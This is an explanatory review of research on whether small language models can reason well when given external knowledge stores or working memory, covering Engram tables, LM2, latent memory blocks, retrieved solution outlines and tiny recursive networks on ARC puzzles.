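A store of facts reliably helps a small model know more. Whether it also helps the model reason depends on how separate a network's knowledge is from its reasoning, and researchers disagree about that. Some think a small network could keep its reasoning skills and look up nearly everything else. Others think those skills consist largely of knowledge, so a network stripped of knowledge would reason badly. Experiments on trained networks don't fully support either view. Reading and logic seem to hold up fairly well when a network loses stored facts, but arithmetic does not.

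### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls the proposed small network a "cognitive core". In a post quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, he describes a model of a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for capability. He explained the idea at length in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

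In Karpathy's account, pretraining does two unrelated things. The network learns facts from the internet, and it develops general procedures for solving problems, because finding patterns helps it predict text. He suspects that the facts hold models back, since a model that remembers a great deal relies on its memory when it meets something unlike its training data. He thinks today's models are so big because most internet text is so poor that compressing it takes a huge number of parameters, and most of that compression is memorising. A network trained on a carefully refined collection could be far smaller, and he guesses that about a billion parameters would be enough.

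That number is a guess, and Karpathy offers no experiment to support it. He also concedes that the core would need some basic knowledge, because a model that looked everything up could not reason internally. The dispute is therefore over how much knowledge reasoning needs, and whether a model can retrieve that kind of knowledge as needed.

Looking up simple facts already works well. *Co-LMLM* reports that a 360-million-parameter network with a database performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions, and better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But those questions need almost no reasoning, so the result supports only the half of Karpathy's proposal about looking up facts, not the half about reasoning.

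*HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact network that did well on MATH and GSM8K after training on only 40 billion distinct tokens, less than a tenth of what the smallest Olmicro model saw. The paper interprets this as a partial separation of reasoning from factual coverage, and proposes adding a knowledge store later. But the training text may explain much of the result. It consisted of material formatted as tasks, and only a fraction came from explicitly factual sources, so the network may have seen relatively few facts but many examples of how to solve problems.

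### Why reasoning might need stored knowledge

Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, makes the sceptical case. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after using it many times. If networks learn the same way, a network that lost the examples might lose the technique too. Goedecke also cites Anthropic research showing that a question about dogs activates a pattern for dogs in a small model, and also patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" or "pet" in a large one. If good reasoning uses broad ideas, and those take many parameters to represent, no database will make up for a small network.

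Looking things up also takes knowledge. A model must recognise that a problem about medical tests requires Bayes' theorem before it can look the theorem up, and that recognition is closer to expertise than to general intelligence.

Reasoning can also help a model recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared the same models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, so their stored knowledge stayed constant. Reasoning improved recall even on questions that had no steps to work through. When the researchers extracted a short list of facts from the reasoning and gave it to the same model with reasoning switched off, most of the benefit remained. Apparently, generating related facts had helped the model retrieve the right one. When the reasoning included invented facts, the final answer was also much more likely to be false. An accurate store of facts could therefore improve reasoning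 indirectly by supplying true intermediate facts, at least on questions where the difficulty is knowing the facts.

### Which documents teach a model to do sums

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that influenced a model's answers. They asked two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions each. The factual questions were about things such as the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved simple two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations.

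The exact way to measure a document's effect is to remove it and train the model again, which is impossible for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect instead:

influence(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on document x, the direction in which that document pushes the parameters. H is the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly the rest of the training data resists a push in each direction. ∇f measures how the log-probability of the model's answer changes with the parameters. A large positive influence means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. As a check, removing the most influential documents from a smaller training set and retraining the model reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

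They then ranked five million documents by influence for each question. With the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents containing the answers to many intermediate steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, were in the collection but had little influence.

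Text showing how to do the calculation did influence the reasoning answers. Documents that explained how to find a slope, in formulas or program code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question generally helped with the others, but generally not with a different kind of problem. Most factual questions had no such overlap in influential documents. Text from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the training mixture.

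So the models were not looking up memorised answers to sums, which is evidence that reasoning is more than recall. But they had learned each procedure from documents about that procedure, which counts against the idea of a general intelligence that needs no particular knowledge. Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could concentrate on text that demonstrates procedures rather than cover every case, which is close to Karpathy's refined collection. A core trained this way would still have to hold the procedures itself, because a database of facts such as birthplaces could not supply them.

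The five million documents are only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside that sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the documents that ranked highly were clearly relevant. The method also does not account for the attention layers or any training after pretraining, and the study tested only easy mathematics problems.

### Cutting memorised text out of a network

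A direct way to test whether knowledge and reasoning separate is to remove one and measure the effect on the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method uses the curvature of the loss. If a network has memorised a passage, a small change to the right parameters stops it reciting the passage, so the loss on that passage curves sharply. Each memorised passage depends on different parameters. When curvature is averaged over a large sample of text, directions in parameter space that matter for only one passage therefore look flat, while directions that many texts share keep a moderate curvature.

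Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens, then deleted the flattest components from some of the feed-forward matrices. The model recited much less of its training data and got worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic. It largely kept its ability to answer factual questions from a supplied text and to reason logically, and it improved on some tests of logic.

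This result suggests that the components that support arithmetic are specialised and narrow, like those that hold facts. A cognitive core that reads and draws inferences would still be possible, because software can supply sums as easily as dates. But the result counts against expecting a pure "reasoning" part of a model to do mathematics unaided.

Facts may also be hard to remove cleanly from a network, because it can store the same fact separately for different kinds of task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* tracks individual facts through the training of two other open models and reports further evidence of this. Facts that a model first learned to state when generating text usually became available in other kinds of task, but facts it first learned through those other tasks often did not carry over to generation.

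### Switching off Engram's table

Engram seems to offer a cleaner experiment because its lookup table is separate. Cheng and colleagues trained a model with the table, then blocked the table's output and retested the model. It kept 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests and 81 to 93% on reading comprehension tests. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts, and that understanding a supplied text depends mostly on the rest of the network.

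They say little about the tests in between, but Kellogg calculated the losses from their chart. The model lost 33% on BIG-Bench Hard, 38% on GSM8K, 56% on a ten-language version of GSM8K, 64% on MATH, and 24 to 42% on programming tests. At first sight, the table supplied between a third and two thirds of the model's ability in mathematics and logic.

Cheng and colleagues warn against reading the results that way. The model always had the table during training, so blocking it gives every later layer inputs unlike those it was trained on. A drop in score therefore reflects both the loss of whatever the table stored and the disruption to the rest of the network. The test can't separate these effects, and disruption probably hurts a long calculation, where one wrong step spoils the answer, more than a short question about a passage.

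Comparing Engram with an equally large mixture of experts gives an idea of how large the disruption is. Cheng and colleagues do not specify which version of Engram-27B they used in the switch-off test, so the table below assumes it was the final one.

| Test | Score with the table on | Points lost by switching it off | Points gained over a model trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50.7 | about 36 | 1.9 |
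| MATH | 30.7 | about 20 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 60.6 | about 23 | 2.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 55.9 | about 18 | 5.0 |
| C3 (reading, in Chinese) | 63.6 | about 4 | 3.5 |

With the table off, the model would score about 11 on MATH, below the 15.2 of the dense model with less than a sixth as many parameters. So turning off the table does not isolate Engram's "reasoning part". A model trained without a table scored 48.8 on TriviaQA because it stored its facts in its experts. Turning off the table therefore shows where Engram stored its facts, but gives little evidence of how many more facts the table allowed it to hold.

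A study of image generation shows how far the two measurements can diverge. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) added Engram tables to a network that produces a picture as a sequence of tokens. They measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Switching the tables off after training raised the FID from 4.89 to 115, and filling the trained tables with random numbers also severely worsened image quality. Yet when they trained a network from the start with fixed tables of random numbers, its FID was only 0.10 worse than with learned tables. The network came to depend on the tables it was trained with, but it hardly mattered whether their contents were learned or random.

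Language may well differ, because phrases such as names have fixed meanings that a table can usefully store, unlike patches of an image. In the image study, no network with a table beat the plain one, so there was also no gain to explain. But the experiment shows that a large drop in performance after switching off a component is weak evidence about what the component holds.

A small drop is more informative than a large one, because a network that still works without the table can't have depended on it much. The reading comprehension result is therefore the firmest finding of the Engram test. Without the table, the model kept nearly nine tenths of its score on C3, even after correcting for guessing (chance is 25%).

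### How a lookup could leave more layers for reasoning

MATH problems rarely depend on obscure names, so if the table does help reasoning, it must do something other than supply facts. Cheng and colleagues think that it takes over phrase recognition from the early layers. They illustrate this with an example from earlier research on how a network interprets the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the vector for "Wales" represents a country in the United Kingdom. By the fourth it represents a royal title, and it doesn't represent Diana herself until the sixth. A table that recognises "Princess of Wales" could supply much of this at layer 2 and leave later layers free for harder work.

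*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, 2025) gives the idea some support by locating knowledge mainly in a network's lower layers and reasoning in its higher ones. If that is broadly right, a shortcut in the lower layers would effectively make the network deeper.

To check whether this happens, Cheng and colleagues compared Engram-27B with the mixture of experts layer by layer, using a measure known as centered kernel alignment (CKA). It works on a set of inputs, in this case named entities from a public dataset, and uses the network's internal vector at the last token of each name. For one layer of one model, it computes the similarity between every pair of names, which gives a large grid of numbers K. For one layer of the other model, it computes a second grid L. Then

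CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L) )

where HSIC measures how closely two grids vary together. The result is near 1 if the two layers group the names in the same way, for instance if both put Napoleon close to Alexander the Great and far from the Milky Way.

For each Engram layer, Cheng and colleagues found the five most similar layers in the mixture of experts and averaged their positions, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Layer 5 of Engram corresponded to about layer 12 of the other model, and many other Engram layers were also ahead. They also applied each network's final prediction step to the vectors in each of its layers. Engram's early layers were closer to its eventual prediction than the early layers of the mixture of experts were to theirs.

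Both measurements fit the proposed mechanism, but they don't show that it improves reasoning. The CKA comparison used the last token of names, where a table of phrases should help most. The table might not help with a number or an equals sign in the middle of a calculation. The two layers could also group names similarly without doing the same job, and getting close to a final prediction early is useful only if the prediction is right. Most importantly, neither test examined what the later layers did with the extra computation supposedly available to them.

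CKA can also give different results from simpler measures of change. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, measured how two kinds of further training changed a model's internal vectors for mathematics problems. The kind that changed them less by direct measurement appeared more disruptive when measured by CKA.

Test scores are a better guide to whether the mechanism matters in practice, and they are mixed. Among the reasoning tests, Engram gained most on the puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard, as the mechanism would lead us to expect. But the Qwen team's table should have saved early layers the same work, and their equal-size exchange did not consistently improve reasoning. *Let the Gate Decide* cites a study of scientific reasoning in which this kind of memory helped with some inputs and hurt with others, so the researchers steered whole questions towards the table or away from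 it. A more direct test would be to remove layers from a network, add a table, and see whether it still reasons as well as the original.

### Updating only the table

If the table holds knowledge and the network holds skills, a developer should be able to teach a model new things by changing the table alone. Wu tested this by training Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on seven tasks, one after another. Each task was to produce the correct grammatical form of a word in a different language, such as Navajo, Northern Sami or Armenian. Each had 5,000 training examples, none of which contained the test words.

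Wu compared three ways of learning seven new tasks. The first changed only the table rows that the training examples used, about 0.2% of the table in total. The other two used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. One kept training the same matrices throughout, and the other trained a fresh set for each task and then merged it into the main weights. To see how much each method disturbed existing abilities, Wu measured the change in the model's internal vectors on mathematics and programming problems unrelated to the new tasks.

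| Measure | Original model | Table only | One LoRA throughout | New LoRA for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in vectors, mathematics | none | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Change in vectors, programming | none | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| Mathematics problems solved, of 128 | 71 | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Unreadable mathematics answers | 56 | 59 | 96 | 33 |
| Programming problems solved, of 64 | 51 | 55 | 52 | 55 |
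| Accuracy on the new tasks at the end | not tested | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |

Updating the table disturbed the vectors least, and the disturbance stayed roughly constant from the first task to the seventh. This is because the model processes a text exactly as before if the text uses none of the changed rows.

The mathematics scores don't show which method best preserved mathematical ability. The marking software counted an answer as wrong if it could not find a final result in it. Of the answers it could read, no version of the model got more than one wrong, so the scores mostly reflect whether the model finished its answers in a readable form. The programming results are better evidence. After the table updates, the model still solved every problem it had solved before. With the single LoRA it failed seven of those problems, and with the separate ones six, though it also solved some new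 ones.

The model learned less with the table than with LoRA. Right after training on Navajo, it got six of 64 test words right with the table and 23 with either LoRA. In Armenian, it got 61 with the table and 63 or 64 with LoRA. The tasks also interfered with one another in the table because they shared rows, including the rows for the fixed wording around each question. With the table, the loss on earlier tasks rose about as much as with the single LoRA and nearly twice as much as with a new LoRA for each task.

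Applying a grammatical rule to an unfamiliar word is closer to a skill than to a fact. A table indexed by the last two or three tokens seems poorly suited to storing a skill, because an unfamiliar word may lead to rows that training never changed. This would fit the view that facts are easier to move out of the network than procedures. But Wu's comparison does not isolate this cause. Each task changed between 8 and 24 million numbers in the table, whereas a LoRA had 2.79 billion, so the table may have had too little capacity to learn the tasks. Wu also ran the experiment only once, with the tasks in a single order.

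Wu nonetheless recommends putting all new knowledge in the table and solving the interference there, for example by protecting the rows that every task shares. A follow-up, *Delta N-gram* (2026), keeps the original table intact and writes changes to a separate patch, so a developer can undo them. There is a strong case for this when a company wants to correct facts without risking the rest of the model, but Wu's own results favour changing the network to teach a model a new skill.

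## Can working memory or stored solutions help a small model reason?

Small models reason better when a memory holds the steps of the current problem or a method for solving it. The gains are largest when the model would otherwise answer immediately or in a few words, and they shrink when it can write out its reasoning in full. Nearly all the language-model experiments compare a model with and without its memory, so they cannot show that a small model matches a larger one. The best-known exceptions are two tiny networks that beat large language models on visual puzzles, after training on worked examples from the same puzzles used in the test.

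### What a small working memory can replace

Someone writing a long book can usually write the next sentence by remembering the purpose of the current chapter, section and paragraph, without keeping every earlier sentence in mind. Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for artificial languages in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits of Reasoning*.

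Each text in these languages is the bottom row of a hidden tree. A root symbol produces d child symbols at random, each child produces d more, and so on for h levels, so the text has n = dʰ symbols. In one language, the symbols are colours, and a child never has the same colour as its parent. A text in that language is valid if the rest of the tree can be coloured without breaking this rule.

A model that writes such a text from left to right and sees only the latest stretch will almost always produce an invalid one if d is large enough relative to the number of colours. The early stretches settle the colours higher up the tree, and later stretches contradict them. A model that can also rewrite a small working memory can produce the language exactly. It only needs to store the symbols on the path from the root to its current position, plus a few neighbours at each level. With three children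 per symbol, tripling the length of the text adds one level to that path, so the memory grows with log n, while the context it replaces grows with n.

The second language shows how limited context reduces coherence. Every symbol is +1 or −1, and a child copies its parent with probability ρ and otherwise takes a random value. The sum of all the symbols in a text measures how strongly it leans toward one value. If each parent has d children and the tree has h levels, the variance of that sum divided by the text's length n grows like (dρ²)ʰ in the true language, but like (dρ²)ʷ for a model whose context covers only w levels. With d = 3 and ρ = 0.9, a model that sees 81 symbols of a 6,561-symbol text covers four of the eight levels, so its variance should be roughly 2.43⁴, or 35, times too small. When Gaitonde and colleagues trained small transformers without working memory, the results came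 close to such predictions. Transformers with working memory stayed close to the true language even with a context of 64 tokens.

The proof assumes a perfectly regular tree in which each symbol depends directly only on its parent. It shows that a suitable memory exists, but not that a network will discover it. In the experiments, Gaitonde and colleagues wrote the correct memory contents into the training text, which is much harder to do for ordinary documents because nobody knows their hidden structure. The theorem shows that memory can substitute for context length, but not that it can substitute for parameters, since a far larger network with the same short context would fail in the same way. Large models now have long contexts in which they can write notes, so the result gives a small model no advantage over them.

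### Slots inside the network

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LM2*, built a working memory into a language model. They took the Llama 3 design with 16 layers and 1.2 billion parameters and gave every layer 2,048 memory slots, each a vector of 2,048 numbers. Tokens read the slots through attention, as they read earlier tokens. The layer then updates the slots:

M_new = g_in · tanh(E) + g_forget · M

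M is the old content of the slots, E is what attention has just retrieved, and tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. The two gates, g_in and g_forget, are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes as it reads. When g_in is near 1 and g_forget is near 0, new content replaces the old, and the opposite setting preserves a slot. A third gate controls how much of the memory reaches the rest of the layer. Reading, writing and gating take six matrices of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers in each layer, or about 0.4 billion parameters across all layers. Kang and colleagues report that the memory adds 0.5 billion parameters in total, bringing LM2 to 1.7 billion.

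They tested it on BABILong, which scatters the sentences of a short story through a long irrelevant text. The model must then answer a question about the story, such as where an object ended up. The scores below are averages over ten types of question.

| Length of text | Meta's Llama 3.2, 1.2B | Plain network, 1.7B | LM2, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story alone | 40.7 | 75.0 | 92.5 |
| 1,000 tokens | 39.5 | 50.6 | 78.3 |
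| 2,000 tokens | 38.6 | 46.3 | 65.8 |
| 4,000 tokens | 36.8 | 42.2 | 55.9 |
| 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 28.2 | 31.2 | 39.9 |

The 86.3% improvement claimed in the abstract is measured against Meta's network, which is smaller than LM2 and was trained differently. The plain network is the fair control because it has as many parameters as LM2 and was trained on the same text. On a simple average of the five rows, LM2 scores a little over a third higher than the plain network, which is still a large gain.

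The gain is much smaller in long documents, where a working memory should be most useful. Beyond 8,000 tokens, LM2 and the plain network both scored 15.0 on questions that require combining two facts. A third of LM2's remaining lead came from counting questions. Meta's smaller network with an ordinary text search scored far higher than LM2 on both types of question about relations between people and things, 55.8 against 24.0 and 72.0 against 38.8.

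Kang and colleagues also tested a larger model, Meta's 3.2-billion-parameter Llama, on the stories alone. It averaged 52.6, 40 points below LM2, which is just over half its size. But the plain 1.7-billion-parameter network, which has no memory, also beat Llama, by 22 points. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25, the plain network scored only 28.0 and LM2 scored 29.4. The plain network is therefore unlikely to be a better general reasoner than Llama, and the training text or the test conditions probably favored it on the stories.

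Familiarity with the stories can inflate BABILong scores. *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025) reports that the Recurrent Memory Transformer, a small memory model fine-tuned on BABILong, lost much of its accuracy when the stories mentioned places it had not seen in training. The drop occurred even with no irrelevant text around the story. Running the same test on LM2 would show how much of its lead comes from a general ability to track facts.

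### Memory blocks in place of written steps

Most reasoning models use their own text as working memory. They write out intermediate steps and read them back, which takes one run of the network for every token written. Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, tried to keep the intermediate work inside the network. Their method, Reasoning in Memory, adds eight short blocks of filler after the question, each made up of an opening marker, two memory tokens and a closing marker. The network computes a vector at each position, and later positions can use those vectors through attention. Because the blocks are the same for every question, the network can process the question and all the blocks in a single run.

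A model has no reason to use such filler unless training gives it one. In the first of two training stages, the model has to predict the next step of a written solution after each block. The loss is

L = −Σₜ λₜ · log p(step t+1 | question, blocks 1 to t)

An attention mask hides the other written steps, so the network has to work from the question and the blocks. The weights λₜ fall from 1 to 0 over the stage, starting with the earliest steps. The second stage drops the written steps and trains the model to give the final answer after every block, with more weight on the later blocks.

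Aichberger and Hochreiter trained three networks on 386,000 grade-school math problems and tested them on GSM8K. The smallest was GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Network | Answers directly | Answers after memory blocks | Writes out its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4 | 33.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.9 | 42.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.2 | 48.8 | 66.9 |

Each row compares the same network under different training, and the blocks add 13 to 18 points over answering directly. They add almost no delay. The one-billion-parameter Llama began its answer after 16 milliseconds with or without the blocks, and after 420 milliseconds when it wrote out its steps.

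In the table, the one-billion-parameter network with memory blocks scores 42.1, while the three-billion-parameter network scores 36.2 when it answers directly. The larger network scores 66.9 when it can write out its steps, and the smaller one also does better by writing than by using the blocks. The blocks therefore make up for the threefold difference in size only when the larger network can't use written steps as working memory.

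Written steps gain more from model size than the blocks do. They lead the blocks by six points for GPT-2, seven for the one-billion-parameter Llama and 18 for the three-billion one. One likely reason is that all the blocks pass through the network together, which limits a chain of dependent steps to the number of layers. Each written token starts a new pass, so the chain can be as long as the text. The one-billion-parameter network's accuracy stayed near 43% across a wide range of block numbers and sizes.

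Aichberger and Hochreiter also report a score of 51.4 for that network, higher than the 49.1 it got by writing out its steps. The higher score counts a problem as solved if the answer after any of the eight blocks is right. Reaching it in practice would require knowing which block to trust, so they treat it as a sign of potential, not as the method's performance.

### Retrieving a method

A store of solved problems might show a model how to solve a new one, which a store of facts such as birthplaces cannot do. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) condenses each solved problem into a short entry. In its summary form, the entry gives the problem type, constraints, subgoals, strategy and key operations. For a new question, the model first writes a few tags describing the kind of reasoning involved. Software then finds the entries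 with the most similar tags and puts them before the question, leaving the model's parameters unchanged.

In one example, the problem is to find how many cards remain after some are gone. Without the store, the model answered with the total number of cards. With a retrieved entry containing the pattern "total, part, left", it also did the subtraction.

The method is meant to let models reason in fewer words. Zhang and colleagues compared full written reasoning with a short draft, in which the prompt asks for very brief notes, and with a short draft plus retrieved entries. All three columns of scores are for the same seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B.

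| Test | Full reasoning | Short draft | Short draft with memory | Tokens written (full, draft, memory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.4 | 67.9 | 89.3 | 299, 51, 187 |
| MATH | 72.8 | 43.0 | 71.0 | 569, 100, 460 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 60.8 | 41.0 | 70.5 | 321, 46, 143 |
| MMLU science questions | 62.1 | 60.4 | 67.0 | 453, 48, 277 |

The advertised gains of 21 to 30 points on the first three tests are relative to the short draft. Compared with full reasoning, the memory version is about two points worse on both mathematics tests, five points better on science and ten points better on BIG-Bench Hard. The puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard come in families that share a format, so the store probably often contains a solution to nearly the same puzzle, which is the most favourable case for retrieving a method.

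Some of the gain has little to do with what the entries contain. The model reasoned at greater length with the memory, writing three to six times as many tokens as it did with the draft alone. In a separate test on 500 MATH problems, entries picked at random raised the score from 43.0 to 50.2, more than half of the gain from the best retrieval method, which reached 56.2. Zhang and colleagues credit relevance for the gains, and it did add the other six points.

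The time savings are modest. A MATH problem took 5.12 seconds with full reasoning and 4.49 seconds with the memory, but writing the tags and searching added about 0.68 seconds. By those figures, the memory saves no time on MATH, although Zhang and colleagues report that their method is faster than full reasoning on every dataset, even with retrieval included. A plain keyword search takes about a millisecond and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

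The form of the stored entry also matters. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, summaries raised the short-draft score of the large model DeepSeek-V3.2 from 55.0 to 61.7, while complete worked solutions lowered it to 43.3. The set has only 30 problems, so the 6.7-point gain is two problems. Still, a full solution to a different problem could plausibly mislead a model where an outline of the method would not.

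None of these experiments compares a small model that has the store with a large model that lacks it. Large models also benefited from the store on AIME. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-plus scored 85.0 with summaries and short drafts, compared with 75.8 with full reasoning and no store, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 75.0 compared with 74.2. Since large models can use the store too, a small model may gain from it without catching up.

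### Memory that shapes training

A store can also help train a model and then be removed. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) used one for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Models with a billion parameters or fewer get so few answers right that they have few rewards to learn from.

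Le and colleagues keep one store of successful attempts and another of failed ones, with each attempt saved as a vector that represents its text. For a new attempt with vector a, software looks up attempts at the most similar earlier questions and computes two extra rewards:

R_exploit = −‖a − c‖

R_explore = 1 − max cos(a, f)

Here c is the average vector of the retrieved successes, and f stands for each retrieved failure in turn. The software rescales both numbers according to their recent range and adds them to the ordinary reward for a correct answer. An attempt can therefore earn some reward for resembling past successes or differing from past failures, even when its final answer is wrong.

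The table gives GSM8K scores at the end of training, averaged over three runs. Every comparison is with the same network, either before training or after training with other rewards.

| Network | Before training | Ordinary rewards | Rewards based on length | Rewards from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.8 | 27.5 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| Falcon3-1B | 32.9 | 10.9 | 35.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.3 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 40.5 |

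Much of the benefit is more stable training. With ordinary rewards, Falcon3-1B learned to earn the small rewards for correct formatting and lost two thirds of its accuracy. Le and colleagues saw no such collapse in any run that used both memory rewards. But for the same model, a simple reward based on answer length did slightly better than the memory.

The study of memory-guided training did not test a larger model, but results from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough comparison within one family. Qwen2.5-7B, which has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest model in the table, scored 91.4 on GSM8K with full reasoning and no memory, while the smallest model scored 33.7 after memory-guided training. The prompts and scoring rules differed, but this can hardly explain a gap of 58 points.

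### Tiny networks on ARC puzzles

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version. In 2025, two very small networks outscored much larger language models on both benchmarks. Sapient's *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced the first network, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) followed with the simpler Tiny Recursive Model. The scores for the large models come from *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026).

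| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, public puzzles | 27 million | 41% | 5% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | undisclosed | 28.6% | 0.7% |

The baselines here are larger models, and DeepSeek-R1 has about 96,000 times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model. But both large models date from early 2025, and the Tiny Recursive Model was not the best specialised system of its year. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.0% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark.

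The Tiny Recursive Model is a single network of two layers that runs over and over. It keeps two sets of vectors, the current answer y and a scratchpad z, and x stands for the puzzle:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

The network goes through this cycle three times in each round and has up to 16 rounds to improve its answer. A full attempt passes through 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers, counting repeats, so the network does far more arithmetic per puzzle than one would expect from its seven million parameters. This is an extreme case of the layer reuse that makes Inkling 2 Mini's active count ambiguous. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model uses two networks, one that updates often and one that updates rarely, and its attempts pass through 384 layers.

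Jolicoeur-Martineau tested which parts of the design matter on very hard Sudokus, using 1,000 puzzles for training and about 423,000 for testing. The full design solved 87.4%, compared with 55.0% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Merging the answer and the scratchpad into one set of vectors lowered the score to 71.9%, and a four-layer version with twice the parameters scored 79.5%. With so little training data, the larger network probably memorised more and generalised less.

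The separate answer may mainly guard against memorising. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained a plain version with one set of vectors, which solved over 99% of its training Sudokus but at most 57.4% of new ones. They then made some of the numbers in each vector change slowly and others quickly, and let only the slow ones determine the answer. This version beat the two-part design by 3.8 points on Sudoku, and by 5.4 and 0.5 points on the two ARC collections. The network seems to need a slowly changing state between its calculations and its answer, rather than two kinds of memory.

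ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the source of the hidden-puzzle scores in the table, is the most thorough study of the ARC results. When the ARC Prize team replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about five points of the original. Repeated refinement mattered much more. Adding one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both made only one pass on the test. Carrying a state from round to round seems to help mostly by teaching the network to correct its answers.

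The network trained on 960 puzzles, including the 400 in the test. The training data included the worked examples from those 400 but not the grids the network would have to solve, so the answers did not leak. When the team trained the network on the 400 test puzzles alone, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance came from fitting the test puzzles, and relatively little from skills learned on other puzzles.

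At test time, the network receives the new grid and an identifier that selects a learned vector for that puzzle, but it does not see the puzzle's worked examples. Training has to encode the rule in the network and that vector beforehand, so the system cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifier it has never trained on. The Tiny Recursive Model solves no puzzles if the identifier is blank or random. Training and testing on 100 hidden puzzles took more than nine hours and cost $148.50. A language model reads the worked examples in its prompt and answers without training on that puzzle. The table therefore compares the scores of systems trained for hours on specific puzzles with those of language models seeing the puzzles for the first time.

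The vectors behind the identifiers form a lookup table that the usual parameter counts leave out. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) gives the size of the Tiny Recursive Model as seven million parameters plus these vectors. The training set of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model had up to 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of each puzzle, each with its own identifier. If each vector has 512 numbers, the width that Glass and colleagues used for Sudoku, the table holds up to 960 × 1,000 × 512, or about 490 million, numbers, which is 18 times the network's 27 million parameters. The total is still far smaller than 671 billion, but part of the system's success comes from a large store of puzzle-specific information.

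Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model can fail on a puzzle with a single unknown cell, despite its good scores on hard puzzles. They attribute this to the design's faulty assumption that the network's state settles once it reaches a solution. In practice the state can keep changing, and the network abandons a correct answer.

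## How large are the closed frontier models?

Outsiders know the size of a leading closed model only to within a factor of about three in either direction. Published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have ranged from 1.5 to 9.7 trillion parameters. Developers published the sizes of GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, so readers could check the older comparisons with those models, but developers of closed models no longer usually disclose sizes. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item about Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, lists the parameter count, architecture and training data as undisclosed.

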